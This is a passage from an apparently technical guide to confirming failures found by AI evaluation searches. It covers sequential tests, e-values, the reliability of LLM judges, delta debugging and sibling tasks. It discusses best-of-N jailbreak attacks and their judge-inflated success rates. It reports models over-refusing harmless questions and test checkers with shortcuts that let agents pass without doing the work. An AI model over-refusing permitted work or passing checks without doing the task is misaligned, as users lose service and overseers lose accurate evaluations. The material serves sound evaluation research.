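and these levels add up to 5% however long the search goes on. The chance of any false acceptance was then 3.2% after fifty rounds. But the tests become very strict. The chance of accepting a valid candidate fell from practically 100% in the first round to 91.4% in the tenth and 65.1% in the fiftieth. A failure search run on this schedule would miss more of the real failures it finds late, so it makes sense to collect candidates and test them in groups if the repairs can wait.

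Mahato and Dhungana also use three verdicts. They call a release validated if the data show that it meets the requirements, report a violation if the data show that it doesn't, and call every other case unresolved. A candidate failure that doesn't meet Holm's threshold also belongs in the unresolved group, because a p-value too high to show that it fails more than 5% of the time doesn't show that it fails less often than that.

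### Stopping early

Most of the 555 candidates don't need all ten runs. If the threshold is four failures, the engineer can stop at the fourth failure, because later runs can't undo it, or at the seventh pass, because the total can no longer reach four. The verdicts are the same as after ten runs, so the error rates don't change. In the example, this saves about 1,500 of the 5,550 runs.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops much sooner. It compares two failure rates, here 5% and 60%. After each run, the engineer updates a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 60%, divided by their probability if it is 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A failure multiplies it by $0.60/0.05 = 12$, and a pass multiplies it by $0.40/0.95 \approx 0.42$.

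She stops when the ratio leaves a range whose ends depend on the error rates she will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of confirming a candidate that fails 5% of the time, and $\beta$ the chance of rejecting one that fails 60% of the time. Wald's limits are

$$\text{confirm if the ratio is at least } \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{reject if it is at most } \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both errors set at 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.053. One failure brings the ratio to 12, which isn't enough to confirm the candidate. A second failure in a row brings it to 144, and she confirms. If the first runs all pass instead, the ratio is 0.075 after three and 0.031 after four, and she rejects the candidate. Mixed results take longer. A pass, a failure, a pass and a failure give 25.5, which confirms the candidate. If the first run fails and all later ones pass, she needs seven passes before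 she can reject it.

Wald's limits are slightly stricter than necessary when the ratio moves in large jumps, because the ratio usually lands well past the limit it crosses. Here the actual error rates are about 1.7% for accidents and 3.0% for frequent failures. An accident takes 4.8 runs on average and a frequent failure 3.5, so the whole list takes about 2,600 runs. The engineer would confirm about 58 of the 60 frequent failures and 8 of the 495 accidents. The six-run rule with a mark of 2 confirms about 58 frequent failures and 16 accidents in 3,330 runs, so Wald's test confirms about half as many accidents with fewer runs. A mark of 4 in ten runs confirms far fewer accidents than either, but takes about twice as many runs as Wald's test.

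A candidate that fails 30% of the time takes more than six runs on average, longer than candidates that fail much more or much less often, and the test confirms it about 58% of the time. Wald's guarantees cover the two failure rates the engineer specified and anything more extreme, but not the rates in between.

### Checking an ordinary test after every run

Wald designed his limits to be checked after each run, but checking an ordinary p-value that way and stopping as soon as it drops to 0.05 raises the rate of false confirmations well above 5%.

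Suppose a candidate fails 5% of the time and the engineer can run it up to ten times. If she tests it once, after the tenth run, she confirms it with three or more failures, which happens 1.2% of the time. If she tests after every run, she confirms it as soon as it fails on the first run (a p-value of 0.05), twice within the first seven, or three times within ten. This raises her chance of confirming the accident to 8.3%. Over the whole list, she would confirm about 41 accidents instead of 6.

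Each p-value is correct for an engineer who planned to stop at that number of runs. If she checks ten times, she has ten chances to get a low p-value by luck, and she accepts only a low one, because after a high one she just runs the input again. The chance of a false result grows with the number of checks. If she keeps going indefinitely, the p-value of an input that fails exactly 5% of the time is certain to drop below 0.05 eventually.

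*E-values* solve this problem. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. Because an e-value can't be negative, it can reach 20 at most one time in twenty when the null hypothesis is true, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Confirming a candidate when its e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

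A betting analogy explains why the engineer can safely keep looking at the results. Suppose she stakes one dollar against the null hypothesis and bets everything she has on each run, at odds that are fair if the candidate fails 5% of the time. If it does, no rule for when to stop can make her average winnings positive, and her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. If she does reach 20 dollars, the candidate probably fails more than 5% of the time.

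Wald's likelihood ratio is exactly such a bet. It multiplies by 12 after a failure and by $0.40/0.95$ after a pass, and for a candidate that fails 5% of the time the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.40}{0.95} = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1$$

If the candidate fails less often than that, the average is below 1. The engineer can therefore start with the ratio at 1, check it after every run, stop or continue as she likes, and confirm the candidate if the ratio ever reaches 20. She can also add more runs a month later, which would invalidate an ordinary test. To limit the chance of any false confirmation among 555 candidates to 5%, she can use Bonferroni's correction and raise the threshold to $555 \times 20 = 11{,}100$. A candidate reaches this threshold with four failures in a row, or five failures within eight runs.

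Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values to control language-model agents that test scientific claims. In their system, POPPER, one agent proposes an experiment that could refute the null hypothesis, and another runs it on existing data and reports a p-value. POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value with the formula

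$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and stops when the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate allowed, or when it has used up its budget of experiments.

In one run, POPPER tested the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first experiment had a p-value of 1.0, which brought the product down to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third gave no p-value, and the fourth, with 0.00047, raised the product to 30.78. The allowed error rate was 10%, which set the limit at 10, so POPPER accepted the claim. These figures fit $\kappa = 0.5$, for which the formula is $0.5/\sqrt p$, but only if the third experiment counted as a p-value of 1. Without that experiment, the product would be about 61. Counting a failed experiment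 against the claim is cautious, and here it did not change the verdict.

To measure the error rate, Huang, Jin and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets, so that any relationship the agents found had to be false. On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of these false claims, close to or below the 10% it was set to allow. A version that combined the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling evidence from independent tests, accepted 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. Fisher's method does not account for stopping early. It also assumes that the tests are independent, which may not be true when an agent keeps returning to related data. The comparison therefore shows that POPPER's method is safer in this setting, but not how much of the difference comes from early stopping.

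That safety reduces the power to detect real effects. POPPER accepted 63.8%, 58.0% and 59.1% of the true claims, compared with 74.1%, 80.0% and 65.0% for the version with Fisher's method, although a method that accepts more false claims will naturally accept more true ones too. Part of the loss comes from converting p-values to e-values. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single experiment would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. POPPER's conversion has to work for any statistical test its agents might choose. An engineer rerunning a candidate has only passes and failures, so she can use the likelihood ratio directly, and two failures in a row take it past 20.

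## When the grader is wrong instead of the system

The thresholds and e-values above rely on counts of verdicts, and a verdict can be wrong, for example when a verifier misreads a photograph. More runs can expose the mistake only if the grader does not repeat it.

A grader makes a *random error* when it gives the same response different verdicts on different occasions. It makes a *systematic error* when it gives a response, or a whole type of response, the same wrong verdict every time. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request in all ten runs. If the grader has a random 5% chance of mistaking each refusal for a harmful reply, the chance that it reports four or more failures is 0.1%. If it always makes this mistake on refusals worded like these, it reports ten failures. The candidate then meets any threshold, and the likelihood ratio that served as an e-value reaches $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion.

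Grading each response several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random error, but it also makes the grader's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, even when that verdict is wrong. If a grader gets a particular response wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three gradings is wrong 22% of the time and a majority of eleven 8%. But if it gets the response wrong 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time.

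### How often judges contradict themselves

Researchers measure a grader's random error by having it judge the same saved responses repeatedly. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge three times whether each summary was consistent with its source article. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also compared the verdicts with human labels using *balanced accuracy*, the average of *sensitivity* (the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures) and *specificity* (the share of acceptable responses that it passes). Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

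| Judge | Self-agreement | Accuracy, one grading | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting raised accuracy by one to three points. Qwen3 usually gave the same verdict across repeated runs, so most of its remaining 19 points of error is probably systematic, unless the human labels are wrong. The last column shows that a more consistent grader isn't necessarily more accurate. Without random sampling, a model gives the same verdict every time, yet all three models were slightly less accurate.

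Even at temperature 0, a judge that runs on a shared server can give different verdicts on the same comparison. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare saved answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, ten times each. Two gradings of the same comparison disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark and 9.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate on the first benchmark was 4.9%, but it gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the rest, two gradings disagreed about 40% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

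These judges chose the better of two answers, which may be harder to do consistently than marking one answer right or wrong. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged each of 100 answers to factual questions true or false five times, and none of its verdicts changed.

An experiment can also make a systematic error look random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. But Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first. A judge that always picks the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly in this design, though it is perfectly predictable. Some of the 13.6% may therefore be a preference for one position. (With 29 pairs and one provider, the figure is a rough guide anyway.)

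*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured consistency and position preference separately across 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves but clearly favored one position. For Qwen, the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points from an even split. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the judges' agreement with the labels ranged from 65% to 96%.

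A judge can be much more consistent than it is accurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. On a scale where 1 means identical markings, two runs on the Hausa stories scored 0.82 against each other but only 0.08 against human markings under strict matching. The human annotators also agreed with each other much less than the judge did with itself, so part of the gap comes from the task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, concludes that repeating the grading with such judges makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

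The direction of the bias depends on the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten models on 600 question-and-answer pairs. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. Accuracy rarely changed much. Two equally accurate graders can therefore produce very different lists of failures.

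### Searches that collect grader errors

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making models that take audio input refuse harmful requests, compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 that they considered safe. In all 43, the model clearly refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative. The judge apparently flagged these responses because of their topic.

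A search rewarded by such a judge tends to collect these inputs, because a misread refusal gets the same reward as a harmful reply. Even a search that only samples repeatedly will collect misreadings if it makes enough attempts. *Best-of-N* attacks slightly alter a harmful request and resample the reply, up to 10,000 times in the experiments in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it will count about ten successes among 10,000 harmless replies.

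The researchers obtained human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, from five kinds of attack on four models. By their counts, the human labelers agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The percentages printed next to the counts are swapped, but the distribution of scores the researchers describe fits the counts. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the most successful attack, but it became the least successful when the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful.

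Four other judges averaged only slightly above 50% accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. This test was harder than usual because one judge had already flagged every reply, rightly or wrongly, and few of the replies were plain refusals. The result doesn't show that safety judges are useless on ordinary conversations, but it is relevant to lists of candidate failures, which also consist of responses that some grader has already flagged.

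They advise collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful. If the judge misreads every reply to that request, five flagged replies are no better than one.

### Separating the system from the grader

To find out where the variation comes from, an engineer can collect several fresh responses to each candidate, have each response graded several times, and ask people to read some of them. Statisticians call the design *crossed* if the same graders see every response. Suppose she collects five responses to each of four candidates and has each response graded three times:

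| Candidate | "Failure" verdicts out of 3, for each response | Total | Failures according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 3, 3, 0 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| B | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 9 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

Candidates A and B have the same total. For A, the grader's verdicts on any one response always agree, so the variation comes from the system, which fails on some runs and not on others. For B, the grader's verdicts on every response are mixed. The human readers find that the system failed all five times, so the grader's random errors were masking a very consistent failure. C and D have identical verdicts, and only the human readings show that C is a real failure and D is a systematic grader error.

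Let $q_r$ be the chance that the grader marks response $r$ as a failure. With $R$ responses and $G$ independent gradings of each, the overall share of failure verdicts has variance

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_r)}{R} + \frac{\text{average of } q_r(1-q_r)}{RG}$$

Grading each response more times shrinks only the second term, while adding responses shrinks both. If the engineer is limited to 15 gradings and can easily generate more responses, she gets the most precise estimate by grading 15 responses once each. For a candidate like A, that gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for five responses graded three times each. Repeated grading is mainly useful for measuring how much of the variation comes from the grader. Neither term includes systematic error, so the design needs human readers to detect it.

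The readers shouldn't know the grader's verdict, since it could sway them on borderline cases. They should also read some responses that the grader passed. Reading only the flagged ones shows how many are false alarms but not how many failures the grader missed.

In an audit of the judges used for *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with requests that breach research integrity, three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five ways of framing the requests. All three agreed on 88.3% of the responses. Agreement was lowest for covertly worded requests, both among the people and between the people and the judges, so an audit limited to plain requests would have made the judges look better. The people used the same rubric as the judges, so the audit tests whether the judges applied the rubric correctly, not whether the rubric is right.

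Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used a crossed design on 141 responses to safety prompts, with three judges, five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and repeats accounted for less than 0.5%. The share from repeats is small partly because averaging over so many gradings cancels random error, and Messing found large variation between repeats for a single response. The design can measure how much judges differ, but determining which one is right requires outside labels, as Messing notes.

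### Three judges and one response

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes a search meant to confirm the failures it finds. It starts from 45 seed prompts that test reasoning, instruction following and tool use. A model rewrites a seed, for example by adding a misleading requirement, and a small target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers once. Three judge models then compare the answer with a written specification of correct behavior. If all three vote "fail", the failure counts as confirmed, and if they disagree, a fourth model decides. If no failure is confirmed, the search rewrites the prompt and tries again, for up to five attempts in total. It confirmed a failure for every seed, 38 unanimously and 7 after arbitration.

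The target never answers the same prompt twice. Each new attempt uses a new rewording, and the reliability analysis reuses saved verdicts. Khandelwal sent 15 of the successful prompts to another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and reports from a preliminary reading that many worked there too. That suggests some of the prompts are difficult in general, but it doesn't measure how often the original target fails on them. All 45 are therefore still candidate failures. If the target failed on each rewording only 20% of the time, five attempts would produce at least one failure 67% of the time.

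Agreement among the judges is evidence that the target failed on that one occasion. It guards against a single judge making a mistake or being unusually strict. In each of the seven splits in the saved verdicts, two judges voted "fail" and one voted "pass". The fourth model agreed with the majority every time.

Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses, yet their Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was slightly negative. Khandelwal explains that this happens when nearly all verdicts are the same. The search itself helps to bring that about. It keeps one confirmed failure per seed, so a response that all three judges passed never enters the calculation, and the judges had almost no opportunity to agree on a pass. (The percentages also seem to describe the 30 seeds of an earlier pilot. One "pass" vote appears as 3%, which fits 30 seeds but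 not 45.)

Judges can also agree because they share a mistake. One seed asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation, and its specification counts a long answer as a failure. The target gave a long answer, which two judges and the arbiter marked as a failure and the third judge passed. A person might agree with the third judge, since the prompt did ask for detail. Khandelwal wrote the specifications and acknowledges that nobody else validated them. If a specification is wrong, adding more judges who follow it will increase agreement without correcting the error.

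*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides direct evidence that judges share mistakes. For several of the harmful requests, its four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. On replies that three judges had all misjudged, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual, with an accuracy of 17% in one case. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

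### Correcting a failure rate for grader errors

If an engineer knows how often a grader errs in each direction, she can correct an average failure rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The grader reports a failure either because there was one and it noticed, or because there was none and it raised a false alarm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as

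$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true rate})$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed failure rate of 20% becomes $0.15/0.85$, or 17.6%, after correction. An observed rate of 5% becomes zero, because false alarms alone would produce it even if the system never failed. An observed rate of 3% becomes −2.4%, which is impossible for a true rate, so either chance played a part or one of the grader's error rates was misestimated.

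The engineer has to estimate those error rates from responses that people have labelled, and the estimate of specificity needs to be very precise when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871, and its specificity of 0.968 came from 3 false alarms among 94 pairs. The 95% Wilson interval for that false alarm rate runs from 1.1% to 9.0%. If a failure search observed a 5% failure rate using a grader with the same uncertainty, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5% across that interval.

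A poor grader makes the correction practically useless. When the grader does little better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, each percentage point of noise in the observed rate becomes nearly seven points in the corrected one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires, at a minimum, that the grader flag real failures more often than acceptable responses.

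Even with an excellent grader, the correction works for an average over many inputs and can fail completely for a single candidate. Suppose a system never fails, and a search runs it once on each of 10,000 inputs. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 will raise about 500 false alarms, which could be random or systematic. If the grader has a 5% chance of misreading any response, ten fresh runs of each candidate with a threshold of four failures will confirm about 0.5 of the 500 candidates on average. If it instead misreads every response to 500 particular inputs and none to the others, the same test will confirm all 500.

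In the systematic case, the correction still gives the right average, because it turns the observed 5% rate over the 10,000 inputs into zero. But for each of the 500, it turns an observed 100% into $0.95/0.85$, or 112%, although the true rate is zero. For every other input, it turns 0% into −5.9%. These errors cancel over all 10,000 inputs, but the engineer's list contains only the 500. The grader's specificity on those inputs is zero, and she can't infer this from the 0.95 she measured on ordinary responses.

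A grader's error rates can also change between systems. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of responses could raise a safety judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful responses it missed) by up to 24 percentage points. Error rates measured on one chatbot therefore may not hold for the next version if it writes differently.

People can catch grader errors on an individual candidate by reading its responses. They have fewer to read if they wait until reruns have removed most of the candidates that failed by chance. In the earlier example, a threshold of four failures in ten runs reduced 555 candidates to about 57. Reading two flagged responses for each would take about 114 readings, and an error that the grader makes every time would show up in the first response read for that candidate.

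## From one reproducible input to a failure mode

Once the engineer has rerun her candidates and read some of the responses, she has a shorter list of inputs on which the system really does fail, and often. But each entry is a single input, and the failure may come from something no other input shares, such as an odd reflection in one photograph.

Reruns of one input are poor evidence about a group of inputs because they all share that input's failure rate. Imagine a model that always fails on half of the possible wordings of a question and never on the other half. Thirty runs of one wording would show a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Thirty different wordings, run once each, would show a rate near 50%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If an engineer draws $m$ inputs from a group and runs each one $n$ times, the average share of failures has variance

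$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{mn}$$

where $p$ is the failure rate, which differs from input to input. More runs per input shrink only the second term, just as repeated grading did in the formula for graders. The input that the search found shouldn't be one of the $m$, because the search picked it for failing.

### What each repetition leaves unchanged

An AI agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that manages the model's input, carries out its actions and ends the run. An engineer can try to reproduce an agent's failure by rerunning the same input, rewording it, switching to a different task, or changing the model and harness.

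| What she changes | What a repeated failure supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | This input fails at a certain rate | Any detail of the input, the test apparatus or the grader |
| The wording or other surface details | The exact wording isn't the cause | Something else about this task |
| The whole task, except the suspected trigger | The agent makes this error on other tasks too | A habit that has nothing to do with the trigger |
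| The simulator, harness or model | The error doesn't depend on the part she replaced | A flaw that the old and new parts share |

An agent's run is hard to repeat exactly when it has many steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five restored runs agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved and restored that position as well, all 24 states matched the original. The final grade never changed in this experiment, which used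 a scripted agent that retried failed tools. With a real agent, though, reruns could agree perfectly with one another and still differ from the run the search found.

The next step is to reword the question, which takes little effort. The close variants in Huang and colleagues' tree search, which swap a name or attribute, are one example. If the variants fail too, the failure doesn't depend on the original wording. If they pass, the failure may still be general, because the rewording may have removed a word that causes failures in many other questions.

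The bug that lets a car drive through a street barrier in CARLA would recur however many times the test was rerun there, but running the test in a second simulator would probably reveal the bug. A pass in the second simulator wouldn't be enough to prove that the failure came from CARLA, though, because the second simulator might leave out a physical detail that matters on real roads.

### Removing parts of a failing input

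Before building a new task around a suspected trigger, the engineer has to identify one. *Delta debugging*, a method that Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed for ordinary software, does this by removing parts of a failing input while the failure persists. The algorithm splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input with each part removed. Whenever a smaller version still fails, it continues from that version. If none fails, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. The result is called 1-minimal. A smaller failing input may still exist, because removing two elements together might preserve the failure.

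Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, use delta debugging to find out why language models refuse harmless questions. One model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, and delta debugging reduced the question to the single word "kill". No model could fulfil "kill" alone as a request, so the refusal of that word isn't very informative. It is better evidence that the model answered the full question when only "kill" was changed to "terminate". Across existing sets of wrongly refused questions, rewriting the offending fragments reduced refusals by 69% on average. In the remaining cases, the fragment may not have been the whole cause, or the new wording may also have triggered a refusal.

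Zhou and colleagues also put the fragments into new questions. Another model used "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes" to write a question about deceiving the audience at a magic show, and the tested model refused to answer it. Several models checked that each new question was harmless, which left about 1,000 questions per tested model. Unlike rewordings, these questions are new tasks with the same suspected trigger, so a refusal is evidence that the fragment causes refusals outside the question it came from.

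### Delta debugging when outcomes vary

Classic delta debugging runs each reduced input once and treats that result as final. If the original input fails only 60% of the time, then after the algorithm removes a part unrelated to the failure, there is a 40% chance that the next run passes and the algorithm wrongly restores the part. The chance that it makes five such removals in a row is only about 8%.

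*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) replaces the single run with a statistical comparison. Its version of delta debugging shortens a test from the front and doesn't remove pieces from the middle. In the paper's illustration, a rover leaves its track at the 17th waypoint of a circuit. The rover still leaves the track when the program starts it at the 9th waypoint and then at the 13th, but stays on when started at the 15th. It leaves the track again when started at the 14th, so the reduced test runs from the 14th waypoint to the 17th.

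One test can fail in several ways, so Valle and colleagues first run the original test repeatedly and cluster its failures. They keep the largest cluster, assuming the most frequent failure is the most critical, although a rarer one could be more dangerous. They then run each shortened version of the test 30 times and count the failures that belong to this cluster.

A shortened test has to pass two comparisons with the original. The first uses Fisher's exact test to check that it fails at least about as often. The limit is an odds ratio of 1.68, where the odds are the number of failures divided by the number of passes. An original that fails in 18 of 30 runs has odds of 1.5, so a shortened test would need at least 15 failures in 30. The second uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the measured characteristics of the failures, and the program accepts the shortened test if the p-value is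 above 0.05. A high p-value doesn't show that the failures are the same, as Valle and colleagues warn about their comparisons between algorithms.

Running 30 simulations at every step is slow because each simulated day of elevator traffic takes four to six minutes. A faster method runs each shortened test once and provisionally keeps it if the failure is typical, meaning within 1.96 standard deviations of the original test's average. Otherwise, it runs the shortened test 30 times and, if necessary, returns to an earlier version. It also runs the final test 30 times to check it.

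They tried both versions on two systems. One was an industrial program that assigns elevators to passengers with a randomised algorithm, tested on six days of traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers each. The other was a small rover that a neural network steers from camera images, tested on three simulated racing circuits. The randomness in the rover tests came mainly from the simulator and from delays in processing and communication. Judging by the medians, the faster version took less time than the basic one in all nine scenarios and removed more of the test. The time saving was statistically significant in three scenarios and the extra reduction in five.

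The reduced tests also failed more reliably than the originals. In three of the elevator scenarios, both versions' tests reproduced the failure 100% of the time. For the rover, the faster version reached a median of 100% on two circuits and over 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues report that the reduced tests improved on the original in every elevator scenario, but they show the originals' rates only in charts and don't state the size of the gain. Their significance tests compare the algorithms with each other, not the reduced tests with the originals.

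The method itself produces part of the improvement, because it rejects a shortened test that fails clearly less often and accepts one that fails more often. Valle and colleagues don't make clear whether the published rates come from the same 30 runs that led to acceptance. If they do, luck may also contribute. But luck can't explain rates of 100%, because a test that fails 80% of the time would fail 30 times in a row only about once in 800 attempts.

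Their own explanation is that a long run gives random variation more time to build up before the critical moment. If a rover reaches a sharp bend at an awkward angle in half of its runs, and leaves the track in 90% of those, the full test fails 45% of the time. A reduced test that always starts at the awkward angle fails 90% of the time, which makes it better for debugging, but that rate applies only to runs that reach the bend at that angle.

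### Sibling tasks

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) extends the earlier tree search to agents and adds a test of whether each error recurs on new tasks. It starts from 14 tasks in 10 existing benchmarks, in areas such as code editing, spreadsheets, customer service and law. A language model turns each task into new tests, called probes. Each probe has a working environment, an instruction, a checker that tests whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution.

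A broken probe can make a competent agent fail every time, so each probe must pass three checks. First, the reference solution must succeed and an agent that does nothing must fail. Second, the checker's code must be open to inspection. Third, a separate model session compares the instruction with the checker and looks for shortcuts, missing rules and exposed solutions. In 1,451 rounds of building, the first check rejected 349 probes, and the third rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102.

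The reviewer's most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that hides failures by letting an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323 rounds the checker didn't evaluate the requested result, in 255 it imposed a requirement that the instruction didn't mention, and in 220 the instruction left out a rule the agent needed. An unstated requirement causes failures on every run, as a systematic grader error does.

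Some defects survive the checks. Huang, Ma and colleagues examined 20 environments by hand. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others were ambiguous about the output format, for instance because the checker required spacing that the instruction didn't specify. With so small a sample, the true share of environments with either problem could be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The same model, GPT-5.6, builds and reviews the probes, so it may miss the same problems in both roles.

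When an agent fails a probe, a language model reads the record of the agent's actions and writes an explanation. The explanation includes the mistaken or omitted action, the point in the task where the error occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. For example, if an agent computes a total and stops without saving the report, the suspected trigger is the requirement to deliver a file after a calculation.

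The builder then makes *siblings*, new tasks that keep the trigger but change such things as the subject, data, tools or output format. For example, a spreadsheet analysis could become a database query whose result the agent must also save. The siblings go through the same three checks. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a model judges whether the agent made the same error. If the original error was forgetting to save, a wrong calculation in a sibling doesn't count as a recurrence.

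Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search used up its budget. They received these verdicts:

| Verdict | Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurred | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behavior | 3 or more | At least two thirds | 20 |
| Weak | 3 or more | Some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | 3 or more | None | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than 3 | Any number | 25 |

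Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, 21% met the criterion for agent behavior and 51% predicted no further failure. Without the siblings, all 94 would have seemed to plausibly explain a weakness.

### What the two-thirds rule lets through

A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any of its runs. This stops one sibling that fails every time from outweighing the others, but it also treats one failure in three runs the same as three in three. *ProbeAgent* gives no error rates for the rule, so the table below is an original calculation. It assumes three siblings with three runs each, and that the error occurs independently in each run with the same probability.

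| Chance of the error per run | Agent behavior | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| 30% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

An error with a 10% chance per run has a $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, chance of appearing at least once in three runs. It has an 18% chance of doing so in at least two of three siblings, and so passing. An error with a 30% chance per run passes 73% of the time, so "agent behavior" can describe something the agent does in fewer than a third of its runs. Counting a sibling only if the error appears in at least two of its three runs would cut the pass rates to 0.2% and 12%, while an error with an 80% chance per run would still pass 97% of the time.

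But the published verdicts aren't all luck. If every explained error had the same 7% chance of recurring in each run, about 48 of the 94 would recur in no sibling, which matches the observed result, but only about 10 would meet the criterion for agent behavior. Twice as many met it, so some errors probably recur much more often than others.

The rule also can't show that the trigger matters, because the procedure includes no matching tasks that lack the trigger. An agent that forgets to save its work in 30% of tasks, regardless of their content, would meet the criterion 73% of the time for any trigger named in the explanation.

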